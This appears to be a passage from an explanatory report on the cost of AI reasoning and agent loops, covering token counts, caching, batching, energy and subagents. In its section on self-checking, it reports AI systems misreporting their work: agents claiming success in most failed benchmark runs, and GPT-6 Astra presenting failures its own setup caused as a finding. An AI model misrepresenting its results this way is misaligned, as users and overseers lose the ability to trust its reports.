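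In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on larger models, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and a longer list of words that included "check", "verify" and "again". The table gives selected results from both experiments. AMC is an easier competition than the AIME, and EMMA-mini is a set of reasoning questions about images.

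| Experiment | Model | Problems | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with words blocked | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | R1-trained Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Six maths sets | 43.9% | 44.0% | −31% |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | −28% |
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |
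| Wang and colleagues | Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini | 34.8% | 27.5% | −60% |

On the three maths competitions that Wang and colleagues used, the larger models' accuracy changes ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 6. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, each worth 3.3 points, so small differences there mean little. Accuracy fell more consistently on image questions, where Kimi-VL lost an average of 3.4 points across four sets.

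The clearest losses were in smaller versions of Qwen3, with 4 to 14 billion weights, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. With the words blocked, they lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 one. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained by imitation need these words to keep their reasoning coherent, while models trained by reinforcement learning depend on them less. The 1.5-billion-weight model had also learned by imitation and lost little, but its tighter token limit could account for that.

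Blocking the words did not stop the models from checking. In one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and tested its result in both original equations. The unblocked version had gone through essentially the same algebra five times. So the experiments mostly removed repeated checking, and on many maths problems the models did about as well without it. These results are not evidence that a model could do without checks altogether.

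### Checking work that has no answer key

A model can at least recompute a maths answer. For a report, a chart or a research plan, it has to judge whether the work is good enough, and its rechecks are weaker. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave models an open-ended task, let them reflect on their first attempt and try again, and tested whether the second attempt failed in the same way. Its subtitle reports "systematic failures" in the models' reflective reasoning.

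Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. People graded the results by the standard that Epoch applies to its employees. No model met that standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference is a poor judge of its own work, since it will accept results that a person would reject.

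*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test, a pilot in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The missing answers were the kind of signal that an outside test provides, but GPT-6 Astra still had to recognize that its own setup had caused them.

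Hong and colleagues report that the two best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count only 11 tasks in the round, all from one organisation, so the score is a rough guide. But models misjudge their own work in other tests too. The subtitle of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

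Agents that carry out routine office work have the same problem. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models on workflows that span several business apps, and a run passes only if every required result is in place. In one analysis of failed runs, the agent reported success in 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Gemini. Zapier sells automation software and designed the benchmark, and newer models have since replaced some of the models tested. The figures imply that the agents' own final checks caught at most 28%, 16% and 9% of the failures. Zapier's scoring catches the rest because it checks for each required result separately, such as whether the sales team received its notice. A business that can list the required results of its own tasks can check for them after the agent finishes, without relying on the agent's account.

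## What a long reasoning trace costs to generate

The cleanest way to count the tokens that reasoning adds is to run one model on the same questions with reasoning on and with it off. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* with Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. With reasoning on, the model got 77.1% of maths problems right, compared with 53.0% with it off, and wrote an average of 8,728 tokens per problem, 4.5 times the 1,943 it wrote without reasoning. At $40 per million tokens, the price of the top commercial models, the 6,785 extra tokens would cost 27 cents per problem.

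### Why the multiplier varies

Even with reasoning off, Qwen3-4B wrote almost 2,000 tokens per problem because it still showed its working in the visible answer. The multiplier therefore depends heavily on how much the model writes with reasoning off. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same comparison on the larger Qwen3.8-27B. Reasoning raised the average from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens on AIME problems, a multiplier of 1.75, and from 1,488 to 1,800 on an easier set, a multiplier of 1.21.

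Reasoning multiplies token counts far more on tasks with short answers. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on choosing the components of a mechanical simulation, which takes a few dozen tokens without reasoning and a few thousand with it. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 21 times as many tokens when it reasoned. A business using a model to label emails or answer yes-or-no questions should expect a multiplier closer to 21 than to 2.

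Token use also varies by developer. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared open and closed models in the summer of 2025 on trivial factual questions, maths problems and logic puzzles. Providers of closed models hide the traces, so the study counted the output tokens each provider billed. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap was widest on the factual questions, where the least efficient open models used up to ten times as many. On maths and logic, it was less than twofold.

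When Nous Research asked which continent Brazil is on, a version of DeepSeek-R1 used reasoning tokens to double-check its answer and consider whether the question came from a school assignment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b restated the question and answered it. On a maths problem about apple trees, the DeepSeek model averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. Both models are open, so the gap in token use between open and closed models probably had more to do with developers' priorities than with openness. Developers have trained newer open and closed models to use fewer tokens, so the 2025 ratios may no longer hold.

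### The share of the bill that goes to reasoning

In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) used provider prices from May 2026 to calculate reasoning tokens' share of the total cost of a request for 151 pairs of models and benchmarks. In the runs with reasoning, the median share was 94.7%, and in several it was above 99%. The share also rises with the effort setting. On a set of difficult science questions, it was 76.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort and 85.5% at xhigh.

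Benchmark questions are short and usually need short answers, which raises these shares. In the earlier example with an uncached 50,000-token document, reasoning was only about a third of the cost.

### Why writing costs more than reading

A model reads a prompt in one pass, during which the chip loads each block of weights from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens together. Writing takes a separate pass for every token, and the chip loads the weights again on each pass.

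Most of the time spent generating a token goes to loading the model's weights from memory. Qwen3.8-27B's weights occupy about 56 gigabytes. When Luo and colleagues gave their two-chip server one request at a time, it generated about 48 tokens per second, which means it loaded roughly 2.7 terabytes of weights every second. Limiting each chip to 400 watts, slightly below its normal draw, did not slow generation, which is consistent with the chips mostly waiting for data rather than being limited by arithmetic. At this rate, a 10,000-token trace takes three and a half minutes.

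Providers avoid most of this waste by batching, which means processing many users' requests in one pass so that they share each load of the weights. Verma (2026) measured the effect in *Inference for Reasoning Models* for Qwen3-8B on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, assuming a rental price of $4 an hour.

| Requests processed together | Output tokens per second | Chip cost per million output tokens | Latency |
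|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | $7.96 | 1.8 s |
| 8 | 947 | $1.17 | 1.9 s |
| 32 | 3,377 | $0.33 | 2.1 s |
| 128 | 10,230 | $0.11 | 2.8 s |
| Continuous batching | 17,686 | $0.06 | 6.5 s |

Continuous batching starts a waiting request as soon as another finishes, so no place in the batch stays empty. In one test, it cut the cost per token by a factor of 127 compared with running one request at a time. The conditions were favourable, because all the requests arrived together and no answer could exceed 256 tokens. Reasoning traces are much longer, which makes large batches harder to sustain.

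### The memory that a trace occupies

To avoid recomputing every earlier token at each pass, the model keeps a record of each one, called the key-value cache. In every layer of the model, the record holds a key, which the model uses to judge how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Verma gives the approximate size of the record:

memory per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

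Heads are the parallel units in each layer that look back at earlier tokens. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each of these heads stores a key and a value, both made up of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number. That comes to about 164,000 bytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a 10,000-token trace. The text of the trace would fit in about 40 kilobytes.

After loading this model on an 80-gigabyte H100, Verma found room in the cache for 245,088 tokens, and divided that by the length of each request to estimate how many would fit at once:

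| Tokens per request | Requests that fit at once |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 119 |
| 8,192 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 14 |
| 32,768 | 7 |

When the cache is full, new requests have to wait, or the machine drops part of the cache and recomputes it later. Fewer users then share each pass, so each token costs more. In tests of an 8-billion-weight model with long contexts, *DualDecoder* (2026) found that memory limited a chip to 4 requests at once, when it could otherwise have handled 120.

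Doubling the length of a trace quadruples the memory-time it uses, because its record is twice as large on average and stays in memory for twice as long. The cost to the provider can therefore grow faster than the number of tokens. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured this in four models allowed to write up to 128,000 tokens. From the first 8,000 tokens of the output to the last, the energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9, and the machine's speed fell to between 19% and 46% of its initial level. The number of requests running together had dropped by at least 63%, while the chips drew almost as much power as before.

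List prices don't usually reflect this. A customer pays the same for the hundred-thousandth output token as for the first, so short responses probably subsidize long ones to some extent.

Developers can shrink the record by changing the model's design. Qwen3.5-9B does not store a full record in every layer, and Verma found that it had room for 3.8 times as many tokens as Qwen3-8B under the same memory setting. Developers can also discard the parts of the record that seem least important. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) set a fixed limit on the record, which raised throughput from 40 to 219 tokens per second on a consumer graphics card that could otherwise process only two 16,000-token responses at a time. But when *KARA* (2026) tested an existing method of compressing the record with many simultaneous requests, average throughput fell by 11% even though more requests were running at once.

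### What this means for prices

This would lead one to expect output tokens to be priced at roughly five times input tokens, but the ratio is not fixed. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that the best way to run a model depends on prompt and response lengths, batch size and how much of the input is already cached. The real cost ratio must therefore also vary between customers, while the price list averages over them.

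Providers also reuse the key-value record in prompt caching, so cached input can skip the reading pass. No similar reuse can lower the cost of a new reasoning token, because the model has never computed it before. But if an agent loop sends earlier output back to the model at every step, the customer pays for those tokens again as input.

The cost of writing a trace can be worked out from the cost of the machine and its speed. Wani and colleagues provide figures for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips running Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

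1. The server costs about $1 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or $0.00633 per second.
2. It generates 44,400 tokens per second across all its users.
3. Each token therefore costs $0.00633 ÷ 44,400, which is $0.14 per million tokens.
4. A 10,000-token trace costs 0.14 cents and uses less than a quarter of a second of the machine's time.

The cloud price for the same model was $3.60 per million tokens, or 3.6 cents for the trace. That is 25 times the calculated cost, but the calculation assumes a server that is busy around the clock for five years. If it were busy 10% of the time, the trace would cost 1.4 cents. The cloud price also has to cover staff, spare capacity for busy periods and profit. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers and so has an interest in the comparison. For anyone thinking of running a model on their own hardware, the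 first figure to check is how much of the day the hardware would be in use.

The calculation also assumes that throughput does not depend on trace length. If longer traces cut the server's speed to a third, the cost per token would triple. Even a pessimistic estimate is far below the 40 cents that Anthropic or OpenAI would charge for 10,000 output tokens from their top models. Those companies do not publish their generation costs, and their prices also have to cover model development.

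### Waiting for the answer

At 100 tokens per second, a 5,000-token trace delays the visible answer by 50 seconds. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI*, a page on which the independent testing company tracks the speed and price of OpenAI's models, gives the average time to the first token of the answer, in seconds:

| Effort setting | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not available | 2.1 | 1.3 |
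| low | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| medium | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| high | 19.9 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| xhigh | 44.0 | 28.4 | 15.4 |
| max | 148.0 | 147.9 | 57.0 |

On Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, the wait is 44 times as long at max effort as with reasoning off. On Astra, the wait stays close to three seconds up to medium effort, then jumps to about 20 seconds at high. A chatbot user might not notice the change from low to medium but would notice the change from medium to high. None of these delays matter for a report that the model prepares overnight.

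Long traces from some users need not slow down everyone else much. Verma timed 40 short requests alone and then alongside eight longer ones. The median short request took only 2% to 7% longer, because the machine generates one token for every request at each step. But the longer requests in this test were only 800 tokens long. Traces of 20,000 tokens could fill the cache and leave short requests waiting for space.

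Artificial Analysis also measured how much time OpenAI's faster, more expensive services save. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol at max effort on four services, using the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks:

| Service | Cost per task | Time per task | Time to first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex | $0.64 | 27.8 min | 109 s |
| Standard | $1.27 | 23.0 min | 105 s |
| Fast | $2.54 | 14.0 min | 93 s |
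| Ultrafast | $7.63 | 4.9 min | 22 s |

Moving from standard to Fast saves nine minutes at about 14 cents per minute saved, and moving from Fast to Ultrafast saves another nine at 56 cents per minute. A programmer who costs an employer $60 an hour costs $1 a minute, so even Ultrafast would pay for itself if the programmer had nothing else to do while waiting. Fast is less useful in a conversation, since it cuts the wait for the first answer token by only 12 seconds. Flex is half the standard price, but 29% of its requests failed in the tests, so it suits work that a program can retry.

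Verma's batching results suggest one reason why faster responses cost more. Requests finished soonest when the chip handled them one at a time, but this was also by far the most expensive way to run it. A provider that promises more speed may have to serve fewer users per machine, though it may also use faster chips.

### Energy per answer

Luo and colleagues measured the electricity used by their whole server, including processors, fans and power supplies. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B used 313 kilojoules per AIME problem, or 87 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for almost nine hours. With reasoning off, it used 178 kilojoules, or about 50 watt-hours. The energy per token differed by less than 1% between the two modes, so the extra energy came almost entirely from generating more tokens. Measuring only the graphics chips, as many studies do, would have missed more than 40%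 of the total.

A commercial service would use far less energy than these figures, because the server worked on only one problem at a time. When it answered 16 chat requests per second, the energy per token fell from about 30 joules to 0.92. At that rate, the 10,506 tokens of an average AIME response would take 2.7 watt-hours. A busy server would probably use somewhat more for AIME problems, because the chat responses were shorter and easier to batch.

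Yang and Armour tested 86 open models on busy machines, which is closer to commercial conditions. Across 44 pairs with reasoning off and on, turning it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. Among setups that solved at least 80% of AIME problems, energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 watt-hours, for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, to 50 watt-hours, for GLM-4.7. These figures include only the graphics chips. Yang and Armour cite Google's measurements of its own services, in which total energy was about 1.7 times that of the active chips. At that ratio, the range would be roughly 2.6 to 85 watt-hours.

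The range is wide because models differ in both energy per token and number of tokens. Ranking models by token count put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. A company that reports its AI energy use by multiplying its token count by a fixed energy figure could be wrong by a large factor.

Electricity is a small part of the price of an answer. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 85 watt-hours cost 1.7 cents and 2.6 watt-hours cost 0.05 cents. Time on expensive chips accounts for more of the price. Energy use matters more on small devices, where heat and power are limited. *SmartIntent* (2026) describes a small model that turns spoken or written requests into commands for a building's heating and lighting. Reasoning raised its response time by 118% and its energy use by 152%, while the share of valid commands on the standard test rose by 0.8 percentage points, so the system leaves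 reasoning off by default.

### Making each token cheaper

Besides batching, providers have several ways to reduce the cost of a token without changing how many the model writes.

**Speculative decoding** speeds up generation because a model can process existing tokens faster than it can generate new ones. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If the draft model proposes three tokens and each has a 70% chance of acceptance once the previous ones have passed, a single pass yields 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34, or about 2.5 tokens on average. With the standard checking rule, the output follows the same probabilities as it would without the draft model, so quality doesn't suffer.

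The gain in practice is smaller, since the draft model also needs computing time and the main model wastes work on rejected guesses. Verma found that a trained draft model raised throughput by 13% to 30% on two Qwen3 models. A simpler method, which guesses by looking for repeated phrases in the text, cut the speed of a single request by more than half and made almost no difference with 64 requests at once, so whether guessing ahead is worthwhile depends on the traffic.

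Lower precision means storing each weight in fewer bits, so the chip has less data to move. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of setups that differed only in whether they stored weights in 16 or 8 bits. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy, and their average benchmark scores fell by less than 0.2 points.

**Better kernels** can save time by moving less data and leaving less of the chip idle. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chip. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that such improvements had cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, and that a better draft model had made token generation over 15% more efficient. GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, rewrote the kernels and ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model. These are the company's own figures, and it gave no starting cost in dollars to check them against.

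If the two savings are independent and customers received all of them, each token would cost about 30% less (0.8 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70). A trace 44% longer would cancel that out. In Willison's pelican test, moving from high to xhigh effort raised the cost by more than 50%, so raising the effort setting by one step can outweigh the savings from months of infrastructure work.

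## What planning, acting and checking cost over many steps

An agent is a program that lets a model use tools, such as a file editor or a web search. It calls the model many times for one task, and each call includes the whole history of the task so far. Over a long task, the model can read 25 or more times as many tokens as it writes.

### One task from request to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call.

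Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix invoices that show the wrong date. The task might take eight calls:

| Call | New in the prompt | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Writes a short plan and searches the project for the date code |
| 2 | A list of matching files | Opens the likeliest one |
| 3 | The contents of that file | Writes a test that reproduces the fault and runs it |
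| 4 | The failed test | Changes the code |
| 5 | Confirmation of the change | Runs all the project's tests |
| 6 | One failure, in a sales report that uses the same code | Repairs the change |
| 7 | Confirmation of the repair | Runs the tests again |
| 8 | No failures | Tells the user what it changed |

The model plans in the first call but decides what to do next after every result, and the plan could not have anticipated the broken sales report. Calls 3, 5 and 7 run tests, and call 6 fixes a mistake that a test exposed. Larger tasks take more calls. OpenAI gives 30 calls as an example for one user request, and Bolin notes that an agent could use tools hundreds of times before replying.

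### How the cost grows

The model does not remember earlier calls, so the program has to send everything again each time. If the starting prompt has I tokens and each call adds k tokens to the history, the first call reads I tokens, the second I + k, the third I + 2k, and so on. Over N calls that adds up to:

total input read = N·I + k·N(N − 1)/2

The last part grows with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the calls can far more than double the cost.

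For example, a task might take 30 calls on Claude Fable 5.2 and start with a 20,000-token prompt. In each call the model generates 2,500 tokens, 1,500 of them reasoning. The program discards the reasoning and keeps the other 1,000 tokens along with a 2,000-token tool result, so the prompt grows by k = 3,000 tokens per call. Over the 30 calls, the model reads 600,000 tokens of starting prompt and 1,305,000 tokens of accumulated output and tool results, or 1,905,000 in total.

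Only 107,000 of those tokens are new, and they come from the starting prompt and the 29 additions to it. The provider can bill the rest at the cached rate because each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one.

| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with full caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read for the first time | 107,000 | $0.86 | $0.86 |
| Input read again | 1,798,000 | $14.38 | $0.36 |
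| Output | 75,000 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | 1,980,000 | $18.24 | $4.22 |

Caching lowers rereading's share of the bill from 79% to 9%, and output then makes up 71%. The reasoning tokens cost $1.80 either way, but their share rises from 10% to 43%. Halving the reasoning would save 5% of the bill without caching and 21% with it.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $10 per million tokens to store new input in the cache for five minutes and $16 to store it for an hour, compared with the usual input price of $8. The total becomes $4.43 with five-minute storage or $5.07 with one-hour storage.

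Doubling the task to 60 calls raises the cost from $18.24 to $58.08 without caching, but only from $4.22 to $8.84 with caching. Bolin describes the cost with caching as linear in the length of the conversation. That is nearly true of the bill, because the part that grows with the square of the length is charged at a fortieth of the price. In this example, rereading would cost as much as output only after about 320 calls, when the history would be close to a million tokens.

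#### When the reasoning stays in the history

The example assumes that the program discards each call's reasoning. Anthropic says that Fable models keep earlier reasoning in the context by default and that it bills this reasoning as input when the model reads it again. That raises k from 3,000 to 4,500. The task then costs $23.46 without caching (29% more) or $4.69 with caching (11% more).

Reasoning tokens from the first call cost $40 per million to write, $8 when the model first reads them back and $0.20 in each of the 28 calls after that. The total is $53.60 per million, about a third more than the output price. Without caching, it would be $272. Keeping the reasoning in context gives the model a record of why it took its earlier steps, so it may not have to work them out again.

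### What real sessions contain

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the summer of 2026. The main conversations included 3,723 model calls and 993 million tokens. Cached input made up 94.8% of the tokens and output 0.4%, so the models read 260 cached tokens for every token they wrote.

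The engineer used several cheaper Claude models, but at Fable 5.2's prices the same tokens would cost about $817 with caching and about $8,060 without it. Output would account for only 18% of the $817, rereading cached input for 23%, and storing new input in the cache for 59%. The average call stored about 13,000 tokens and generated fewer than 1,000, while the worked example assumes 3,000 stored and 2,500 generated. Some of the stored text was probably old history that the provider had to process again after a cache expired. With caching, output is therefore the largest cost only if the agent writes a lot for each new page it reads. If an agent opens many long files to make short edits, most of the cost comes from reading them the first time.

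Average cached input per call rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last. Within a single task it rose by a factor of only 1.4, so most of what the models reread late in a session came from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting a new session for every task would have cut cached reading by 76%. At Fable 5.2's prices, that would save at most about $143 of the $817. The actual saving would be smaller, because the agent would have to reread any file it still needed, and storing a token in the cache costs 50 times as much as reading it from there.

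Cached rereading also uses more computing than its price suggests. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens the model processes. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that rereading the stored record of the conversation accounted for about 90% of the energy their sessions used. They used a formula that other researchers' measurements support only for short requests, so the true share could be quite different.

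Costs also vary between attempts at the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software repairs four times each. The average repair used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code. For a given model and repair, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files, which put the same text into the history several times. The models, which date from 2025, also consistently underestimated their own token use, and the best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39.

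### What breaks a cache

A provider can reuse stored work only for text that exactly matches the beginning of an earlier prompt. If something early in the prompt changes, the provider has to process everything after it again. At call 20 of the worked example, the prompt is 77,000 tokens long. Reading it costs less than 5 cents if the cache is intact and 77 cents if the agent has to store it all again. Losing the cache once at that point adds about 16% to the cost of the whole task.

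Several ordinary events can cause a break:

- The list of tools changes. Tool definitions come at the start of the prompt, so adding or reordering them affects everything that follows. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex listed external tools in an inconsistent order and lost the cache as a result.
- The user switches model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that each model has its own cache, and on most models each effort level does too.
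- The instructions contain something that is different every time, such as the current time.
- The cache expires. Anthropic's five minutes run from the start of the request that last used the cache, so time spent writing the response counts. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) warns that a slow tool can outlast the cache, and the next call must then store the history again.

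A six-minute test run would cause this last problem every time. In the worked example, a one-hour cache costs 64 cents more than a five-minute one. From about call 17 on, a single expiry costs more than that, so the longer cache is worth buying if the agent is likely to wait more than five minutes even once late in the task.

#### How agent software protects it

OpenAI explained in July 2026 how Codex and ChatGPT Work avoid these breaks. Their shared harness, the software that runs the loop, never edits the history. It adds new messages, tool results and changes in the user's environment at the end, and always lists tools in the same order. It keeps settings, such as which actions need the user's approval, out of the tool definitions and applies them when a tool runs. If the user moves to another folder partway through, Codex adds a message recording the change instead of editing the earlier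 message.

The harness is also designed to keep the history short. It loads tools and add-ons only when the model needs them, so a user with hundreds of connected tools does not pay to include every description in every call. It limits each tool result to 10,000 tokens unless the model requests a different limit. Suppose the tool the model uses in call 10 of the worked example returns a 50,000-token log. Without the limit, the log costs 40 cents when the model first reads it and 19 cents more over the remaining calls. With it, the first 10,000 tokens cost 12 cents in total.

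Cutting too much text from tool results can cost more than it saves. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent made extra calls to work out what was missing and read it again. Cuts work best on text the model is unlikely to need, such as thousands of lines reporting that tests passed.

When a history gets too long, agent software can replace it with a summary, a step developers call compaction. The cached conversation can then no longer be reused, but the next prompt is much shorter. According to Anthropic, the agent should do this while the old cache is still available, because the model has to read the full history to summarize it. Reading the worked example's 107,000 tokens costs about 2 cents from the cache and 86 cents without it. It is therefore cheaper to summarize a long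 session before taking a break long enough for the cache to expire.

### A lower cache price and two opposite results

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, it cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens but kept the base prices at $10 for new input and $50 for output, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Two companies compared the cost of a task on Fable 5.1 with its cost on the previous model, Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost had risen by 20%, but Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports a fall of 54%.

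| | Artificial Analysis | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A mix of benchmarks | Coding tasks for agents |
| Effort setting | max | medium |
| Fable 5 | $3.14 | $5.84 |
| Fable 5.1 at the old cache price | about $5.16 | $4.99 |
| Fable 5.1 at the new cache price | $3.76 | $2.68 |

In the Artificial Analysis test, Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. The extra tokens added about $2.02 per task, and the lower cache price saved about $1.40. In Cognition's test, Fable 5.1 was slightly cheaper than Fable 5 even at the old cache price, and the cut saved a further $2.31. A typical coding task in that test read 3 million cached tokens and wrote 21,000. Cached reading had been the largest part of its cost, but the cut lowered it from $3.08 to $0.77, less than the $1.07 for output.

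The worked example lies between the two. At Fable 5.1's prices, its 30 calls would cost $6.62 with the old cache price and $5.27 with the new one. Output accounts for $3.75 of that, so 36% more output would cancel the saving. In Cognition's coding task, output would have to more than triple to cancel it.

The effort setting also affects cost. Fable 5.1 at xhigh cost $2.72 per task in the Artificial Analysis test, less than Fable 5 at max, and scored higher. Cognition created the benchmark and sells the coding agent Devin, which relies heavily on cached input, so it had reason to choose conditions that favour caching. But its result is in the direction expected from the token counts. Artificial Analysis has since changed its test, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* now gives $10.85 per task for the same model, so the September figures are comparable only with each other.

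The price of cached input fell again with Fable 5.2, to $0.20. Anthropic charges the same for cached input on Claude Opus 5.5, whose output costs half as much as Fable 5.2's. Rereading a long history therefore costs the same on both models, and the choice between them affects only the cost of new input and output.

### The cost of checking

Near the end of the worked example, each additional call costs about 15 cents with caching: 10 cents for output, 2 cents for new input and 2 cents for rereading the history. Five more rounds of testing would add 73 cents, or 17%, with caching and about $5 without it.

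Five rounds is realistic for a task of this length. Bai and colleagues sorted Claude Sonnet 4.5's calls into phases and found that 16.6% were for testing and verification, and another 9.5% were for wrapping up, including final checks. Calls that ran tests often caused sudden increases in cost, because the test results were new text for the model to process.

Newer models may check more than a task needs. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra tends to test thoroughly before finishing coding work, and that its tests can be broader than necessary on small tasks. It suggests instructing the model not to write tests for small, easily reversed changes, and to stop testing once the required checks pass unless a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies more. These instructions keep the required tests, which matters because running code can catch mistakes that the model misses when it rereads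 its work.

Customers sometimes cause the extra checking. Martin, who works at Anthropic, tested six customer-support prompts, each containing one outdated habit. "Verify twice" made the model look up the order a second time for every refund, and "be maximally thorough" led to dozens of unnecessary searches. Switching from an older model to Opus 5.5 lowered the cost, and cleaning up the prompts then cut it by a further 9% and raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Not all of that came from checking less, because the clean-up also removed a pair of contradictory refund rules and an obsolete setting that made the API reject some requests.

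### Subagents

An agent can also hand part of its work to a subagent, a separate copy of a model with its own prompt and history. The subagent runs its own loop and returns a result, so the main agent doesn't have to read the steps in between.

Splitting the work between agents need not cost more. Suppose that in the worked example a subagent makes 15 of the 30 calls, starting from its own 20,000-token prompt. Each agent's share costs $2.11, so the total is almost the same as before. The second starting prompt adds 16 cents, but this is offset because neither agent has to reread the other's history. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) found that runs with a single agent used nearly twice as many tokens on average as runs with several, although the two groups had different tasks.

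Subagents increase token use when they make calls that one agent would not have made. Ten subagents that each make 15 calls to investigate a different possible cause of a fault cost about $21 at Fable 5.2's prices. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of subagents and sometimes more than a thousand. A thousand subagents making 15 calls each would cost about $2,100. Subagents may also repeat one another's reading. Martin explains that they can use the main agent's cache only if they start with exactly the same text, model and effort setting.

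Agents that exchange messages have a further cost. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the tokens left for each call when several agents share a fixed budget:

tokens per call = (total budget − instructions and repeated messages) ÷ (agents × rounds)

If each agent uses 5,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget on instructions and repeated messages, a single agent has 95,000 left for its answer, while four agents that discuss the question over three rounds have about 6,700 per call. *PACE* also cites research in which a single agent answered questions at least as well as a group of debating agents that used the same number of reasoning tokens. Subagents make more sense for work that splits into separate parts, such as searching different sections of a large program, than for discussing a single question.

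In the sessions Vartziotis and colleagues analysed, 106 completed subtasks took 1,334 model calls, an average of 12.6 each, and 59.8 million tokens. That is about 564,000 tokens per subtask, roughly as many as two calls in the main conversation, where the history was already long. Most of the subagents' calls went to Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, so their share of the cost was probably lower than their share of the tokens.

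The main conversation's log recorded only 6 million of those 59.8 million tokens, because it included just the last call each subagent made. The tools displayed no warning that the rest were missing. Anyone who tracks spending through these logs would have to add up the subagents' own records, or use the provider's bill, to find the full cost.

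## What more reasoning buys, and when it makes answers worse

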